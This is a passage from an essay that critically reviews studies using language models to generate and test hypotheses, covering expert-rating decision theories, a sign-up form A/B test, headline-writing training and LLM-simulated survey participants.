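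### Diminishing sensitivity

AutoCog then ran twice with people, using ten experiments and 250 participants each time. In the first run, experts either approved a product or did not. The best theory was a weighted sum in which

weight of an expert = reliability^γ

and γ differs between people. At γ = 0 all experts count equally. At γ = 1, an expert who is 90% reliable counts 1.5 times as much as one who is 60% reliable, and at γ = 10 about 58 times as much, which in practice amounts to take-the-best. This supports the simpler reading of the rule that Binz and colleagues revised by hand, that people differ in how much they discount less reliable experts. A rival theory, in which people switch between two strategies from trial to trial, had about five times the error. On data from an older experiment, the winning theory had an error of 0.038, compared with 0.054 for an ordinary weighted sum.

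In the second run, experts gave numerical ratings. The winning theory was that people give less weight to an extra point when a rating is already high. It converts a rating x to

u(x) = (x + s)^α − s^α

where α is between 0.1 and 1 and s is between 0.1 and 5. It then multiplies each converted rating by the expert's reliability and adds up the results. With α = 0.5 and s = 1, going from 0 to 1 adds 0.41 to a product's value, and going from 4 to 5 adds 0.21.

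Jagadish and colleagues preregistered three predictions of this theory and tested them on 150 new participants. The first was that people would side with it on pairs where it disagreed with an older theory. The second concerned pairs such as [1,4,2,2] and [0,5,2,2], where each number is one expert's rating. The first product is a point ahead with expert 1, at the low end of the scale, and the second is a point ahead with expert 2, at the high end. If the experts are equally reliable, a weighted sum gives a tie, but the new theory favours the first product. (If they are not, the test is fair only if each kind of advantage comes from the more reliable expert equally often.)

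The third prediction was that the same differences between two products should matter less at the high end. For example, the differences between [2,0,1,1] and [0,2,1,1] stay the same when both products are moved up three points, to [5,3,4,4] and [3,5,4,4], but they should have less effect on the choice.

| Test | Participants | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sided with the new theory against a weighted sum | 50 | 63.2% | 55.6% to 70.9% |
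| Sided with it against a simple count | 50 | 67.8% | 61.5% to 74.2% |
| Sided with it against take-the-best | 50 | 63.4% | 56.6% to 70.2% |
| Chose the product with the low-end advantage | 100 | 58.2% | 54.3% to 62.1% |
| Fall in preference when the ratings moved up | 100 | 2.9 points | −0.3 to 6.1 points |

The first two predictions were well supported, but the evidence for the third is much weaker. People chose the target product 77.4% of the time with low ratings and 74.5% with high ones. The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, so a one-sided test was legitimate, and it gave p = 0.036. But the two-sided interval for the difference includes zero, and the effect may be very small.

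People might also just be avoiding products with a zero. That would favour one product in the second test's example, where only the other has a zero, but neither product in the third test's example, where both have one. If most of the trials resembled these examples, avoiding zeros would explain why the second test gave a clear result and the third a faint one. Testing the pair [2,4,2,2] and [1,5,2,2] would help settle this, because neither product has a zero and the new theory still favours the first.

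Jagadish and colleagues call the result "a new and confirmed fact about how people decide". They also note that it resembles prospect theory, a well-known account of risky choice in which people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these grow. The evidence that it applies to expert ratings is new, but the idea could easily have come from a language model's training data. This doesn't count against the theory, since its predictions could have failed.

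### The theory that tied

The second run ended with two theories that had the same error, 0.018. One was diminishing sensitivity. In the other, each person has a threshold, treats any rating at or above it as satisfactory, and ignores further differences. Jagadish and colleagues preferred diminishing sensitivity after plotting the predictions. The threshold theory had predicted a nearly even split for 72 of 134 pairs, compared with 27 for diminishing sensitivity. This makes the threshold theory less informative, but doesn't show that it is false.

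The preregistered study did not compare the two theories directly, and its second test is not decisive either. In the example, a person with a threshold of 1 would choose the first product, a person with a threshold of 5 would choose the second, and anyone with a threshold in between would guess. The theory could therefore explain the 58.2% if the lowest thresholds were sufficiently more common than the highest.

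The theory has more trouble explaining the third test, although Jagadish and colleagues do not use the test for this purpose. With the low ratings in the example, people can tell the products apart only if their threshold is above 0 and no higher than 2. With the high ratings, it must be above 3 and no higher than 5. No single threshold fits both ranges, so everyone would have to guess in at least one version. Even people who applied their threshold perfectly would choose the target product at most 75% of the time across the two versions. Participants chose it 76% of the time. If the other trials were similar, the theory could come close to that figure only if participants made almost no mistakes in applying their thresholds.

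An easy, direct test would have participants choose between products that differ in a single rating, such as [5,2,2,2] and [4,2,2,2], with the difference at each of the five steps on the scale. If the threshold theory is right, each person would notice the difference at no more than one step and guess at the others, so at most 60% of their choices would be correct. Under diminishing sensitivity, people would usually choose the higher-rated product at every step, but make more mistakes at the high end. Another cycle of AutoCog would also have started by looking for an experiment to separate the two theories.

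### A sign-up form with two changes

Companies can run interventions on real customers, but they often change several things at once because they want the best result quickly. Sengupta and colleagues worked with a large consumer brand to test one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that web forms get 3.8 times as many sign-ups if they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. ExperiGen produced this hypothesis by refining an earlier one, that forms at the bottom of a page do badly, using data on existing forms and controlling for the form's position and the type of page.

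The brand randomly sent half its traffic to the old design and half to a new one with both features. The new design produced about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344%. Sengupta and colleagues don't give the number of visitors, but if the traffic was split evenly, chance can't explain a gap this large. This is far better evidence than a correlation across existing websites, where companies with well-designed forms may also have better products.

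The experiment shows that the new design as a whole worked better. It doesn't show whether the layout or the shadow was responsible, because it tested only two of the four possible combinations:

| | No soft shadow | Soft shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Not centred | 3,400 | Not tested |
| Centred | Not tested | 15,100 |

Centring alone, the shadow alone, or only the two together might produce all 15,100 sign-ups. Splitting the traffic four ways (neither change, centring only, shadow only, and both) would have distinguished these possibilities. Moving the form may also have made it visible to more people. If so, sign-ups depended on whether visitors saw the form, and a company whose form was already prominent would gain little by centring it.

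The brand can keep the new design without knowing why it works, but the hypothesis matters to anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere. An increase this large from a cosmetic change is also a reason to look for other differences between the two pages. For example, the old form may have displayed badly on phones.

### Teaching a model why headlines work

Hypotheses can also help in writing new material. In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) had a language model generate hypotheses about headlines, checked them, and used them to guide the training of a model that writes headlines.

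The researchers wanted to keep a model from overusing words associated with clicks, which can happen when developers train it only on which headlines won. *From What Works to Why It Works*, a later account of the research, reports that this kind of training raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. The alternative is to include tested hypotheses in the training, such as that headlines do well when they open a gap in the reader's knowledge or focus on a protagonist.

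In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a talk about the work, Sudhir (2026) explains that the hypotheses come from asking a language model why one headline in an Upworthy test did better than another. His example is a pair of headlines about the death penalty. One got 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the other got 26 from 2,974, which he presents as a 38% increase due to framing. But if the two headlines were equally effective, a difference at least this large would still occur about 27% of the time, so the later check on the hypotheses is essential.

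The guided model's headlines scored higher on a measure of "catchiness" and also won what Sudhir calls a human evaluation. Neither measures clicks from readers who come across a headline while browsing. If the catchiness score comes from a model trained on past clicks, it may also reward features that correlated with those clicks without causing them.

Even a clear gain in clicks would support the hypotheses only as a set. Wang and colleagues say the hypotheses work like constraints on training, and a constraint can help without being true. An instruction to focus on a protagonist might improve headlines just by leaving less room for the word "shocking". To check this, the researchers could train another model with plausible hypotheses that had failed their tests. To find out whether a gap in the reader's knowledge drives clicks, they would need to publish headlines with and without such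 a gap, keeping the rest of the wording as similar as possible.

### Can simulated people take the test?

Having a language model play the participants takes less time and money than experimenting on people, but it can make the test circular. If a model proposes that visitors like empathy and then plays visitors who like empathy, their responses may only repeat the assumption behind the proposal.

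The instructions given to simulated readers can also contain a hypothesis. Jung and An had a model read pairs of headlines, with the winner marked, and describe the kind of reader whose clicks would have produced these results, including what attracts and repels them. Other models then played these readers and chose between headlines. This is a reasonable way to predict clicks, but the description is already a theory of why readers click, so the simulated readers' choices can't independently confirm it.

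This problem doesn't arise when the experiment studies the model itself. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that conversations with fully simulated users differed from those with real users. The researchers therefore took real conversations, rewrote one user message in each, and had an AI assistant continue from there. For four assistants, the rewrite changed the next response in the predicted direction. This is good evidence about how assistants react to users, but it doesn't show how people would respond to a change in the assistant's messages.

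Whether models can stand in for people depends on how closely their choices match. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) found close agreement between the two. They wrote 28 short life stories and asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They randomly varied facts within each story, such as income, age at death and whether the person had a hard time at work. In half of the pairs, they also added filler sentences to both stories to test whether length affected how people weighed the facts. They analyzed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before the human results were public.

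GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. The correlation was 0.33 when the model answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned first, compared with 0.22 between two people. This doesn't mean that the model understands people better than they understand each other. People were inconsistent, and when they saw the same pair again four weeks later, the correlation between their two answers was only 0.49. If people answer at random a fraction r of the time, that correlation should be

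(1 − r)²

which gives r = 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.09 for GPT-5.4 when it answers immediately. The model is therefore a good predictor partly because it is steadier, and partly because it tends to side with the majority.

When testing what drives judgments, it matters more whether a change in the story affects the model's responses as it affects people's. The table sets the human result to 1 in each row. The first two rows show how much income a feature is worth.

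| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Cost of hardship at work | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| Effect of showing a story first | 1 | −5.15 | 1.68 |

The model's immediate answers were close enough to people's that Abdel Haq and colleagues could not rule out equal valuations. With reasoning, the model predicted individual choices slightly better but overstated both valuations. The last row shows a more worrying result. The order of the stories affected the immediate answers about five times as strongly as it affected people, and in the opposite direction. A researcher who used the model to study position effects, like the one in the stockings experiment, would have got the wrong answer.

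Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They collected 29 tests in which organisations had asked people to choose between designs, such as app screens or icons. The tests included 78 choice tasks and 2,073 participants. They gave language models the same images and questions. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite as people in 53% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Adding detailed descriptions of the participants' age, education and personality did not help, and such details did not help much in the life-stories study either.

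The models' reasons were also poor. People tended to mention specific differences between the designs, while the models cited general strengths such as clarity. Sometimes the models cited the visibility of buttons that were identical in every design, so it can't have been a reason to choose one design over another.

The researchers work for or with UXtweak, which sells tests with real participants, so they have an interest in this result. They also argue that a newer model makes no difference because the improvement from 53% to 65% was not statistically significant, but with only 78 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. Unlike Abdel Haq and colleagues, they don't report how often a second group of people would have picked the same favourite. If people's true preferences were split 55 to 45, two groups of 71 would agree on the favourite only about 68% of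 the time. Most of the votes seem to have been more one-sided than that, so chance variation between groups probably explains only some of the disagreement.

The two studies also tested different abilities. People have written a lot about long lives, money and hard work for a language model to learn from, but far less about why they prefer one version of a particular app screen. The design study also required models to judge images and identify the right favourite in each task, whereas the life-stories study combined thousands of choices to estimate a few broad preferences. Simulated people are therefore most likely to be right about well-known preferences and least reliable for subtle or unexpected drivers, which are usually the reason for running an experiment.

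Language-model predictions can still save effort if real results can outweigh them. *LOLA* found that prompting language models for predictions could not replace headline experiments. Instead, it treats a specially trained model's predictions as if they came from a limited number of extra viewers. Suppose the model predicts that 2% of readers will click on a headline, and the prediction counts as much as 1,000 viewers. If 48 of the first 4,000 real viewers click, the combined estimate is (20 + 48) / 5,000, or 1.36%. The prediction matters less as more real viewers arrive.

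The company with the four replies about the rejected job application could similarly use simulated visitors to identify confusing wording and help choose which versions to test first. It would then test those versions with real visitors to find out whether sympathy wins votes.
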